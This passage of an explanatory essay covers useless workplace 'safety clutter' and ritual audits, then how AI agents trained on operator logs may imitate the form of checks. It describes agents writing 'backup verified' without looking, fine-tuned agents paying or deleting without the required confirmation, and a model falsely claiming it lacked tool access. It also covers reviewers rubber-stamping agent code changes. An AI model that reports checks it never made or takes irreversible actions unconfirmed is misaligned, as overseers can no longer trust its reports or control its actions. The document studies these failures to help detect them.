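Combining reviewers can still help if they find different errors. In a later experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

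## How safety activity that protects no one accumulates

Companies often respond to a missed fault by adding something, such as a second signature, a new form or another reviewer, and they rarely take anything away. When Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker coined the term "safety clutter" in 2018, they attributed it to duplication, generalization and over-specification. They also tried to explain why companies keep activities that hardly anyone finds useful.

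### Three ways to add work without adding protection

Duplication means that several activities serve the same purpose. *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) describes a company whose drivers filled in a form before each trip with their route and planned breaks, for a manager to sign. The company later installed live tracking in every vehicle, which an operations center monitored around the clock, but drivers still had to fill in the form. Staff told Provan they needed to know where people were going. When Provan pointed out that they already knew, they agreed they probably didn't need the form.

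A company may also add a duplicate because the original has stopped working. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in Australian construction. An employers' representative described method statements, which set out the hazards of a job and how to control them, that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Nobody read them, so firms added a short card covering the same hazards but kept the long document. Duplication can also create a hazard. One contractor repeated its rules for working at height in so many documents that a single change required about 20 edits. If someone missed one or two, crews had conflicting instructions.

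Generalization means applying a rule to work it does not suit. For example, Provan has seen companies require permits for high-risk jobs and then extend them to every job. Workers filled in five or ten times as many permits, became very quick at it, and stopped treating the dangerous jobs differently.

Extending a check to low-risk cases makes faults rarer among the cases people check. Suppose a company does 1,000 jobs a month, 200 of them high-risk, and a safeguard is missing on 20 jobs, all high-risk. If only high-risk jobs need a permit, one permit in ten covers a job with a missing safeguard. If every job needs one, the share falls to one in fifty. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed a larger share of targets when one picture in fifty contained a target than when one in ten did, but filling in a permit is not much like searching a picture, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

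Over-specification means writing down far more detail than a job needs. In The Safety of Work's *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the 2018 paper, Provan recalls a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable product that any supermarket sold. A consultant told Lim and colleagues in an interview that such documents start small and grow because people add to them after every incident or near miss and nobody takes anything out.

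The 2018 paper is mainly theoretical. It explains how clutter could build up, but Raheemy and colleagues point out that it gives little guidance on identifying the wasteful parts of a particular activity. Lim and colleagues include it among studies that consulted frontline workers or looked at single organizations. Because a worker may see no use for a form that a client or regulator relies on, Lim and colleagues interviewed workers, clients and regulators.

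### Why adding is easier than removing

Rae and colleagues attribute the buildup to two imbalances. Adding a safety activity is easier than removing one, and accidents and outside pressure often prompt additions, while companies rarely have an occasion to review what they already do. According to ecoPortal's *Streamlining Health and Safety*, a software vendor's summary of the research, Rae and colleagues also noticed that organizations typically want strong evidence that a practice does not work before they drop it, but far less evidence that a new one works before they adopt it.

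That difference matters because strong evidence is hard to get. Suppose a firm has 100 building sites, each with a serious accident about once in ten years. The firm suspects that one of its rules is useless and drops it at half the sites. If accidents at those sites then rose by half, the firm would need about sixteen years to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial of a new rule that prevented a third of accidents would take even longer, but companies seldom ask for one. So rules are added without being tested and then stay because nobody can prove they are useless.

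The manager who could remove a useless form also has little to gain by doing so. Removing it saves many people a few minutes each, but the manager may get the blame if an accident follows, even an unrelated one. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies keep old policies for this reason. Provan says that when asked what stops them from removing something ineffective, about two-thirds of people name legal liability and a third worry about removing something that protects workers.

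Besides counting accidents, a company can look at what a safety activity produces. Managers at one mine told Provan that their pre-start risk assessment worked well because workers filled in hundreds of cards a day. The cards were supposed to help workers identify and deal with hazards before starting a job. Provan and the company went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had filled in both on consecutive days, reporting a broken machine and putting off the job each time. On the third day the machine was still broken but the job had to be done, so the worker did it. From then on, the worker ticked the boxes to say everything was fine.

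The cards may have been useful even though only two hazards were recorded on 8,000 of them, because workers may have dealt with others without writing them down. The broken machine is better evidence that the cards failed, because we know the fault was real. The worker noticed it and twice stopped, but nobody repaired the machine after two written reports. More attention to the card would not have helped on the third day, because the company needed someone to read the cards and act on them.

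### What safety work does besides protecting people

A company may have good reasons to keep an activity that does not prevent injuries. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) develop their distinction between safety work and the safety of work. They say the safety of work depends on the surroundings and equipment, the people nearby, how someone does the task, and the tools. Safety work, such as risk assessments, training and injury statistics, can prevent harm only by changing one of these, often through several steps.

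A method statement has an effect only if a worker reads it, remembers it, and does the job differently because of it. If 40% of workers read the document, half of those remember the relevant part, and half of those change what they do, it affects one worker in ten. Rae accepts that some safety work makes a big difference, but people can rarely point to a particular risk assessment and show what it changed.

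Rae gives three other reasons for safety work. The first is to demonstrate safety to others. A worker might think through the hazards of a job because this improves safety, but write them down so that the company can show someone later. The second is for companies to show themselves that they care. Many begin meetings with a "safety moment", a short story or remark about safety, although Rae has never met anyone who seriously believed that this made people safer. Rae thinks it gives people a few minutes in which safety comes first, before they make decisions that trade it off against other goals. The third is to run the management system, which involves collecting data, updating documents and writing reports.

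Some of Lim and colleagues' interviewees suspected less respectable motives. One union representative said that safety departments produce glossy procedures to justify their existence. Two said that employers use the paperwork to shift blame after an accident, by pointing to a procedure the worker did not follow or a form the worker did not complete. These are one side's views of another's motives, but the incentive is real, because when a procedure is too long to follow in full, an employer can nearly always find a step that the injured worker missed.

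### Why auditors examine the paperwork

Inspectors would rather see the work than the documents, but the work is harder to see, and a site can be safe one day and dangerous the next. Provan and Rae give the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even people from the crews' own company have to phone the supervisor to find them, so the crew knows when a visitor is coming. Because documents are always available, much regulation targets safety work rather than the work itself.

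Raheemy and colleagues describe how paperwork can increase even when governments write fewer detailed rules. Under functional regulation, the government makes each company responsible for its own safety system and checks that the system exists, so the company needs documents to prove that it does. This complicates Provan's argument that regulators are not mainly to blame for clutter. Provan cites a 2014 Deloitte report that found about two-thirds of companies' requirements were self-imposed, but a company may impose a rule on itself because it expects an inspector to ask for one.

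The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a similar pattern in 1977. They argued that organizations adopt the formal structures outsiders expect because this brings legitimacy and support. Where these structures would interfere with the work, the organization keeps the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids inspecting the work too closely, since that might expose the difference.

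Contractors have strong reasons to decouple. One told Lim and colleagues it had nine audits in 20 days. Another had four or five external auditors a year, who disagreed about what its safety system should contain. When an audience member asked what to do about clients who insist on clutter, Provan suggested that the contractor first ask them what outcome they wanted and, if that failed, decide what to give them and manage the work "slightly differently". This may spare workers a useless routine, but the client's records then no longer describe the work.

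In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organization's system of controls instead of the work itself. Organizations then arrange their activities to leave evidence that an auditor can check. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". In *The Safety of Work*, Rae describes an extreme case. A manager had to inspect how workers controlled critical hazards, so the workers had to create a hazard on the site to show the manager that they had controlled it.

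Planting a fault can be a good way to test a check, as with the faulty backups, but only if the people being tested do not know about it. The workers at this site had made the hazard themselves, so the inspection could show that they knew how to control it, but not that they would notice an unexpected one.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" to describe a safety activity that provides assurance the facts do not justify. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, cited by Lim and colleagues, use "audit masquerade" for audits that reassure an organization without fixing its serious safety problems. An audit that only confirms that a form exists has a discrimination of zero, because its result does not depend on whether anyone has controlled the hazard.

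### The cost on building sites

On construction sites, clutter takes up a lot of time. Raheemy and colleagues collected examples in focus groups and during about 200 hours on building sites. One crew had three meetings before starting work, the first at 6:25, and began the job at 9:25. One worker spent more than an hour and a half each morning on four forms. Another described a work permit that needed signatures from four departments, although only one had relevant oversight.

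Safety staff also lose time to paperwork. A contractor's employee told Lim and colleagues that in some weeks, administration took up about 70% of the time and left perhaps 30% for seeing what was happening on site. Another contractor had to pull four safety staff off a site to deal with paperwork.

Raheemy and colleagues distinguish conditional clutter, which a company could make useful by doing it differently, from pure clutter, which it should drop. The three early-morning meetings are probably conditional, since one good meeting could replace them. Their examples of pure clutter include training workers for tasks they no longer do, and using a company's total injury rate to judge its risk of serious injuries. Most recorded injuries are minor, so a company can lower its rate by preventing cuts and sprains without making a fatal fall any less likely.

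This lost time could lead to harm. Raheemy and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that serious injuries and deaths in construction arise mostly when a work plan is missing or not followed, or when direct controls are missing or inadequate. While supervisors are filling in forms, they can't plan the work or check the controls.

The argument is plausible, but neither study tested it. Clutter is only one possible reason that serious injuries in North American construction have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. AIHS notes that the research did not establish a causal link between clutter and serious injuries. Raheemy and colleagues chose sites for their variety, so they cannot estimate how common clutter is. They also relied on practitioners' judgments of what was useless.

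Removing clutter would be a better test. Provan says that in controlled experiments, workers showed more initiative on safety when companies removed burdensome activities, and complied better with the remaining rules. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a study of an Australian water pipe renewal program. The study found that safety documents had little to do with keeping crews safe. Removing clutter there also raised productivity. But the crews did highly repetitive work, so documents could add little to what they already knew.

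Behavior and productivity are also easier to measure than rare accidents. Lim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had tested the consequences of removing supposed clutter. This is hard to reconcile with Provan's account unless they meant the effects on injuries. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* describes planned field experiments to measure these consequences.

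### The case for keeping the form

Unlike a conversation, paperwork leaves a record. The next shift can use it to learn about a broken machine, and an investigator can use it to find out who approved a job. It can also preserve the lesson of an accident after everyone who remembers it has left. Queensland Urban Utilities replaced its written pre-start assessment with a discussion because, according to Provan, the form did not produce the conversation it was supposed to. Often an apprentice filled it in alone in the truck while the others began setting up, and they signed it afterwards. The discussion may well be safer, but it leaves less of a record.

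Legal protection is a weaker reason for safety paperwork than many managers think. Provan, who is not a lawyer, argues that excess paperwork can help the prosecution. If a company requires a written assessment before every job and one is missing on the day of an accident, it has broken its own rule. A contractor made the same point to Lim and colleagues, saying that a company is noncompliant if nobody recorded a check, even if a worker did it. This is a reason to require fewer records, but a company with none may struggle to show that it did anything.

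The most serious danger is removing something that works for reasons nobody has noticed. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted to drop their pre-start cards, which they assumed were useless because headquarters required them to be in English and the workers did not speak it. Provan went to see how the workers filled in several hundred cards a day. A supervisor who spoke English sat down with ten or twelve workers, asked each what they thought about the job, and wrote the answers on their cards. If someone repeated another worker's answer, the supervisor asked for something new. Provan said it was the best pre-start conversation Provan had seen in 20 years.

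Provan also credits the cards with the mine's years without injuries, although a good safety record is weak evidence for any single practice. The case shows why reading the cards is not enough to tell whether they help. The 8,000 cards at the other mine had almost nothing on them because workers ticked boxes. At this mine the benefit came from the discussion, so it might not have been obvious from the cards either.

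Provan's test for clutter has three parts: how an activity is supposed to contribute to safety, what evidence gives the company confidence that it does, and whether everyone involved agrees. Agreement can be a poor guide when the danger is rare. Suppose a rule prevents one death in every 10,000 jobs, and a crew does 500 jobs a year. The crew has about a 61% chance of working for ten years without the rule preventing a death, so its members could honestly agree that the rule is pointless.

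Staff surveys have the same limitation. Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023), in *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, asked healthcare staff in the United Kingdom and Australia which safety practices they considered of little use. Staff often named paperwork, duplication and intentional rounding, in which nurses visit patients at set intervals. Such answers help a hospital decide what to investigate, but before ending the visits, the hospital should still find out what problems nurses discover on them.

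### Approving changes faster than anyone can read them

Software companies face a similar problem when agents write code. Many run automated tests on each change, then have a person approve it before it takes effect. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that this approval becomes a ritual once agents produce changes faster than people can understand them.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which agents produce changes, G, with the rate at which a reviewer can properly examine them, H. Proper examination means understanding what a change does and how it could fail. When G is no greater than H, the reviewer can properly examine every change. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each one. Past some threshold, which depends on the work and the tools, the reviewer stops trying to understand the changes and approves them because the tests passed.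 The reviewer still has the authority to approve changes, but nobody with that authority has the capacity to understand them. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum.

After an incident, an investigator may find that everyone followed the process. The reviewer relied on the tests, and the system may have accepted the agent's own statement that it had finished. The approval record is the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change, just as a log entry of "backup verified" is the same whether or not anyone checked the backup.

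Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests can make this worse. Companies often add tests after a failure, much as construction firms add pages to a method statement. The reviewer has no more time, and checking that tests passed is quicker than reading code, so the reviewer reads less code. Over time, reviewers may start reviewing the test results instead of the code, and they become less able to examine it.

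This does not necessarily make the software less safe. Suppose agents produce 120 changes a day, 12 of them faulty, and one reviewer has six hours to check them. Examining a change properly takes half an hour. Looking through its test results takes one minute, or two if the company doubles the number of tests. The reviewer looks at every result, spends the remaining time examining randomly chosen changes, and catches any fault in those. Suppose also that the existing tests catch half the faulty changes and the larger set catches three-quarters.

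| | Existing tests | Twice as many tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on test results | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Changes the reviewer examines | 8 | 4 |
| Faulty changes the tests catch | 6 | 9 |
| Faulty changes that get through, on average | 5.6 | 2.9 |

The reviewer examines half as many changes, yet only about half as many faulty ones get through. But automated tests check only what someone thought to specify. If a change passes every test and still does the wrong thing, such as deleting records the customer wanted to keep, only the reviewer can catch it. The chance that the reviewer examines that change falls from 8 in 120 to 4 in 120. So adding tests can reduce the faults people anticipated while making the company more likely to miss the rest.

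*The Responsibility Vacuum* presents a theoretical model. Romanchuk and Bondar observed no reviewers, and their examples are schematic. If human review capacity (H) is fixed, a high enough rate of generated decisions (G) will exceed it, but this does not show that a particular company has reached that point. Romanchuk and Bondar also assert that review collapses at a threshold, when it might decline gradually. More tests could improve direct inspection if reviewers used them to clear simple changes and spent the time saved on risky ones.

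They see three options. A company can limit how many changes agents produce, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or accept liability for the results of changes that the automated system approves. The second option resembles having a safety lead, which helped some of the agent teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments. It could work without anyone reading every change if the responsible person has time to test the finished system and the authority to stop its release.

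Some agents ask the user for permission before running a command. The approval rate alone would not show whether approval has become a ritual, because a user who approves 99 requests out of 100 may be reading none of them, or may be reading them all and refusing the only harmful one. To find out which, a company would have to measure how well the user tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

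## What an agent learns by imitating a careful operator

When a model is trained on operators' logs, those logs are its only evidence of how the operators worked. What it learns depends on how much of a careful operator's work was logged and on which mistakes the training penalizes.

### The training objective

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write a demonstration as a sequence

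τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

where x is the task, each a is a turn by the operator, with remarks and commands, and each o is what the computer returned. Call the fragments of the whole text y₁, y₂ and so on, and let A be the set of fragments in the operator's turns. Standard supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to minimize

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over the fragments in A

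The computer's replies still serve as context, but the sum leaves them out.

Suppose many logs are identical up to some point, and the operator wrote "verified" next in a fraction q of them. If a model gives that word probability p, its average penalty there is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. The model therefore does best by writing "verified" as often as the operators did after the same text.

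Imitating operators in this way can produce a working check if the log contains what they were responding to. If the log includes the backup's date, the model can learn to write "verified" when the date is recent and to stop when it is old. But the operator may have looked at the date on another screen, or heard from a colleague that last night's backup had failed. Then the logs for good and bad backups look the same until the operator writes "verified" or stops, and the model can only match how often each happens.

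### When the log contains the result

Suppose the two operators in the backup example each wrote half of the demonstrations, and the logs always include the backup's date and size. The attentive operator stops at 90% of faulty backups and the inattentive one at 12%. The logs don't show which operator wrote them, so a model that matches the logs exactly stops at 51% of faulty backups and 2% of sound ones. Its discrimination is 0.49, compared with 0.88 for the attentive operator and 0.10 for the inattentive one.

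The developer can also set the agent to always take the most likely action, instead of choosing actions in proportion to their probabilities. If all the faults are equally easy to see, this agent stops at every faulty backup, because the probability of stopping is 51%. If the inattentive operator had written 60% of the logs, that probability would have been about 43%, and the agent would never have stopped. So an agent trained on mixed records can be better or worse than the people it copies.

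A real model may not match the logs this closely, because failed checks are rare and add little to the total penalty. Suppose the check fails in 1% of demonstrations and the operator always stops when it does. A model that ignores the result and always gives "proceed" a probability of 0.99 pays an average penalty per decision of

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

where a nat is the unit of penalty for natural logarithms. A model that used the result perfectly would pay nothing, so learning to use it saves only 0.056 nats. If a demonstration has 500 fragments with an average penalty of 0.5 nats each, the saving is about 0.02% of the total.

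The penalty is very uneven, however. Each time the operator stops, the model's loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, roughly nine times the loss for an ordinary fragment in this example. There would be 100 such cases in 10,000 demonstrations, and a model could learn from them with enough training. But a developer who keeps only the runs that completed the task would accidentally remove the ones in which the operator rightly refused to delete the database, leaving no penalty for ignoring the result.

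The strongest reply to this arithmetic is that the model has already learned, before fine-tuning, from a huge amount of text, including accounts of failed backups and what people did about them. It may therefore need few or no examples to connect "no backup found" with stopping. This is more plausible for a plain error message than for a backup dated two years ago, which looks wrong only if the model compares it with today's date.

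The reply also depends on fine-tuning leaving the earlier knowledge intact. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 recorded sessions of work at a computer terminal. When they penalized errors only on the operator's turns, as developers usually do, the models became worse at predicting the terminal's output than they had been before fine-tuning. Penalizing errors on the output as well prevented this. Agents trained either way did about equally well on new tasks immediately after fine-tuning, so the worse predictions did not obviously make them less competent. But overall task success is a poor measure of whether an agent responds to a rare failed check.

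Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on demonstrations of map searches and calculations in a simulated environment, then changed how the tools replied. Some tools returned an error or nothing. Others replied that an ID was out of date and supplied the new one. The fine-tuned agent tended to treat replies as confirmation that its action had worked, even when the reply called for a different action. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, in which the reply always confirmed the action.

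Demonstrations may need to include checks that fail. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) reports that training on ideal runs was not enough to make small agents robust at analyzing satellite images. The best results came from runs that included errors and recoveries, with no training on the erroneous actions themselves, which a model can learn to repeat.

### Learning the wrong cue

Even when the result is in the log, a model can learn to respond to something else that usually appears with it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well, the model may learn to brake when the light is on. When the model is driving, the light stays off until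 it brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian. A second model, trained without seeing the dashboard, drives well.

Some of the variables that the learner observes cause the expert's action, while others, called nuisance variables, only correlate with it. The correlation holds in all the demonstrations, including those the developer sets aside for testing, because the expert produced them all. It can stop holding once the learner's own actions determine what happens next.

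De Haan and colleagues trained models to play Pong by imitating an expert, and in one version they displayed the player's previous action as a number on the screen. The model trained with the number predicted the expert's moves better in demonstrations it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, where a model given the car's past path predicted the expert's driving better than a model without it. When driving, however, the model given the past path covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The difference in collisions is less certain because the counts varied a lot.

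In the database logs, the words "backup verified" come just before almost every deletion, so they could be the same kind of cue as the dashboard light. If the agent has learned to delete after "backup verified" rather than after seeing a recent backup date, it can produce the cue itself by writing those words. The order of the steps could also be a cue. If operators nearly always list the contents, display the backup and then delete, an agent can predict the deletion from the first two commands without using their output.

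*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common version of causal confusion, in which a learner that can see its recent history repeats its previous action. Researchers disagree about why such failures happen, and some attribute them to feedback, because the learner's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations did not cover. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either explanation. Each instance has so far needed its own fix or new advice from the expert, which is laborious to collect. Most of this evidence comes from driving, games and robots. A language model starts with far more relevant knowledge than those learners did, so causal confusion may be less common in agents that work with text.

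### When the operator's look left no record

Suppose 90 of 100 databases have a good backup. The operator checks each backup on another screen, writes "verified" if it is good, and stops if it is not. An agent that copies the logs perfectly but cannot see that screen writes "verified" 90% of the time.

| Average for 100 databases | "Verified" for the 90 good backups | "Verified" for the 10 bad backups |
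|---|---|---|
| Operator | 90 | 0 |
| Agent that copies the logs | 81 | 9 |

The agent stops at 10% of the good backups and 10% of the bad ones, so its check does not discriminate between them at all. Comparing totals would wrongly suggest that the agent had learned the job, because it and the operator both write "verified" 90 times.

What the agent does after writing the word can make matters worse. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that a model trained to predict an expert's behavior can treat its own actions as evidence about the world. They call this self-delusion. In the operator's logs, "verified" is excellent evidence, and by Bayes' rule

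P(good | "verified") = (1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1

When the agent writes the word without looking, it has learned nothing about the backup, so the correct probability is still

P(good | do("verified")) = 0.9

The "do" means that someone made the word appear regardless of the state of the backup. Ordinary text prediction uses the first formula no matter who wrote the word. The agent therefore continues as the operator would have after a real check. It might delete the database and tell the customer that the data can be restored.

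The error is larger when the operators in the logs are more careful. Suppose half of the logs came from a colleague who always writes "verified" without looking. The word would then be weaker evidence, and the first formula would give about 0.95 instead of 1. An agent trained only on logs from careful operators would rely on its own "verified" the most.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time. A model of the expert's behavior played three games of 20 rounds without being told which machine was best. When it treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the games. In one of those, it chose the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When it learned only from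 the payouts, it was choosing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three games.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not solve this, because none of them would record what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues show that the agent can learn to discount its own actions if an expert with the missing information tells it what to do in situations it reached by itself. They add that the problem is small when the agent's observations are informative. For example, if the agent displays the backup's date before deleting, it has better evidence than the word "verified".

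Their examples are exact calculations and small simulations, so they do not show how often this kind of delusion occurs in language models. Many developers also later train agents on the agents' own runs, where a false "verified" can lead to a visible failure that the training penalizes. That training may not help when the failure stays hidden.

### Experiments on form and content

Experiments can partly answer whether fine-tuning teaches a model to perform a check that works or only to copy its outward form. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this with mathematics problems in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 long, correct solutions by one model, which included passages that reconsidered or checked earlier steps. They damaged these solutions in various ways, fine-tuned a second model on each version, and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics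 tests.

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

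The model learned well even from solutions whose arithmetic was mostly nonsense, presumably because it already knew arithmetic and needed only to learn how to organize a long solution. This supports the view that an agent can learn the sequence of steps from a demonstration and supply its own understanding of each result. But accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, because one test has only 30 problems.

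The shuffled solutions had the opposite effect. The model trained on them began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Another model, trained on solutions with two-thirds of their steps missing, used such words 45 times as often as the original model but was less accurate. Both had learned to use the words associated with checking without gaining the benefit of checking. Removing those words from correct solutions did little harm, so the useful part of the demonstrations was the logical connection between steps.

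*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what eight reasoning models do after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the later passages kept the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Keeping a right answer is sensible, so these figures do not show that the checks were empty. Overall, the later passages raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

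Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two other models on solutions that stopped the first time an answer appeared, the second time, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on the longest solutions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers also varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of training problems whose solution included a successful correction. As the share rose, the models' chance of correcting a wrong answer at the next attempt stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend.

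These results suggest that a model won't catch more mistakes simply because its demonstrations show more mistakes being caught. But rereading a solution adds no new information. An agent that opens a backup does get new information, and has a better chance of finding an error if it uses it.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested careful conduct by agents more directly, using a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and tasks. The instructions required the agent to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, such as deleting an event or sending an email. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 21,000 examples. About 6,000 of these were demonstrations from the office, all of which followed the rule.

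The training worked in the office, where the original model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks and the fine-tuned model took none. Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the agent the same instructions in an online shop, whose tools it had never seen. In the shop, the original model paid, canceled an order or requested a refund without confirmation only seven times in 547 tasks, while two fine-tuned versions did so 24 and 37 times. The fine-tuned versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchases.

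The fine-tuned versions nevertheless completed more of the shop tasks correctly, 79% and 83% compared with 74% for the original model. A developer who looked only at those totals would have seen the improvement but missed that the training had weakened the original model's habit of asking.

Kovalenko and Redchych think the agent tied the habit to the names of the office tools. To test this, they renamed those tools in a third of the office examples and stated in each tool's description whether its effects could be undone. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. Training on requests that the available tools could not handle made the agent better at declining such requests but less careful about confirming its actions, and unconfirmed actions rose to 64.

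Three other small models also took more unconfirmed actions in the shop after fine-tuning. That comparison is weaker because the original models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, so they had fewer opportunities to do damage. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the training changed only a small add-on to each. Larger models may apply the rule to new tools more reliably.

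The same experiments also show that a small share of the data can teach a model to make a false statement about its own situation, just as a few examples could teach it to respond to a failed check. The first training mix included 1,751 public examples with stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant lacked access to a tool. A model trained on this mix answered 374 of 400 simple requests without using the tool it had been given, and in 255 of these answers it said it had no access to that tool. After Kovalenko and Redchych removed the refusals and limited other examples that began without a tool call, the model used a tool for all 400 requests.

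### What an agent inherits from human work

An agent does not get bored or tired, and it has no job to lose. Unless the developer trains it further, its parameters stay the same while it works, so its thousandth check of the year is no more habitual than its first. A first officer can say "eleven" without looking at the flap indicator, but when an agent displays a backup's date, the date enters the calculation that produces its next words. That calculation may still give the date almost no weight, in which case the agent reports the check while barely using the date.

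An agent can still pick up the effects of boredom and fear from the human records it is trained on. In an extreme case, at the mine Provan studied, only two of about 8,000 pre-start cards identified a hazard. A model trained on those cards would learn to report a hazard about once in 4,000 jobs, even if the workers had noticed and dealt with many more. Software alerts led nurses to tick boxes on operating-room charts for checks they had not seen. A model trained on those charts would do the same, even without the alerts.

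People can miss more faults when they have recently seen few. Agents also have trouble with rare faults, but mainly because of training, where rare failures contribute little to the total penalty. The problem might also arise during a job, because an agent predicts its next words from everything in the session so far. A long run of passed checks could make it more likely to write "passed" again, regardless of the latest result.

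Developers want agents to be quick and cheap to run, so an agent trained for efficiency could drop a useful check that a hurried person would also skip, even though the agent feels no time pressure. In Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office, the model demonstrations left out any step that did not affect the outcome, including rereading a record after changing it. This is reasonable in a simulation where the tools do not time out or half-complete a change, but in a real system, rereading the record is how an operator finds out whether the change took effect.

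### Four predictions

This account leads to four predictions about agents that learned mainly by imitating records of careful work. All four should hold more strongly when the demonstrations contain few failed checks or when the operators relied on information missing from the records.

1. Agents' checks will not track danger. An agent will check most often when a job resembles its demonstrations, whether or not the job is risky. To test this, a developer can give it harmless jobs with familiar tool names and wording, and dangerous jobs with unfamiliar ones. If the agent checks the dangerous jobs more often, the prediction is wrong. The online shop is early evidence for it, at least in small models.

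2. Failed checks will often not stop the action. The test is to replace a good result with a bad one, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent still proceeds. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran a similar test on models that zoom in on parts of a picture. When they replaced every zoomed view with a random part of the picture, one model's accuracy on a set of questions barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.8%. Another's fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, partly because it kept requesting new views until it reached its limit. So some models do depend on what their tools return. Wang and colleagues suspect that the others ignore it because their training rewarded only correct final answers, in which case imitation is not the only possible cause.

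3. Agents will report checks that they did not make. This should be most common where operators wrote "verified" after a look that left no trace in the log. A developer can compare each claim in the agent's work report with the commands it ran, or take away the tool that the check requires. An agent that understands what the word means should then say that it could not check. One that has learned only when the word usually appears will write it anyway.

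4. Training on more demonstrations of checking will add visible steps without reducing harm to match. The developer would count both the checks and the damage on jobs with planted faults, before and after the extra training. Fewer stops at sound backups would not be enough to refute this prediction, since an agent can achieve that by never stopping. The agent would have to let fewer faulty backups through without stopping at more of the sound ones.

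## Agent checks that do not change the next action

Checking for a backup before a deletion is useful only if a bad result stops the deletion. If imitation teaches agents how a check looks more than what it is for, they would probably be no more cautious when the danger is greater, and would often carry on after a check fails. Researchers have tested this by comparing what agents say, know or find out with what they do next.

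*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) provides a simple example from chatbots. Lalwani and Salam gave six models messages from invented users who wanted support for unhealthy habits. When one user wanted to treat flu with whiskey, a model correctly replied that alcohol doesn't kill viruses, then called the habit a comforting tradition and suggested more remedies containing alcohol. Lalwani and Salam call this "performative caution". They found it when they instructed models to validate the user's feelings strongly, though two of the six models stayed safe even then.

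### Second looks in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often return to a finished answer with a phrase such as "let me double-check". Kang and colleagues found that these rechecks rarely change the answer, and that models did more of them on easy mathematics problems than on hard ones. One would expect this pattern if models rechecked out of habit rather than in response to a real chance of error. But they counted only what a model wrote after its first answer. Models wrote more before that point on hard problems, and some of that may have been checking.

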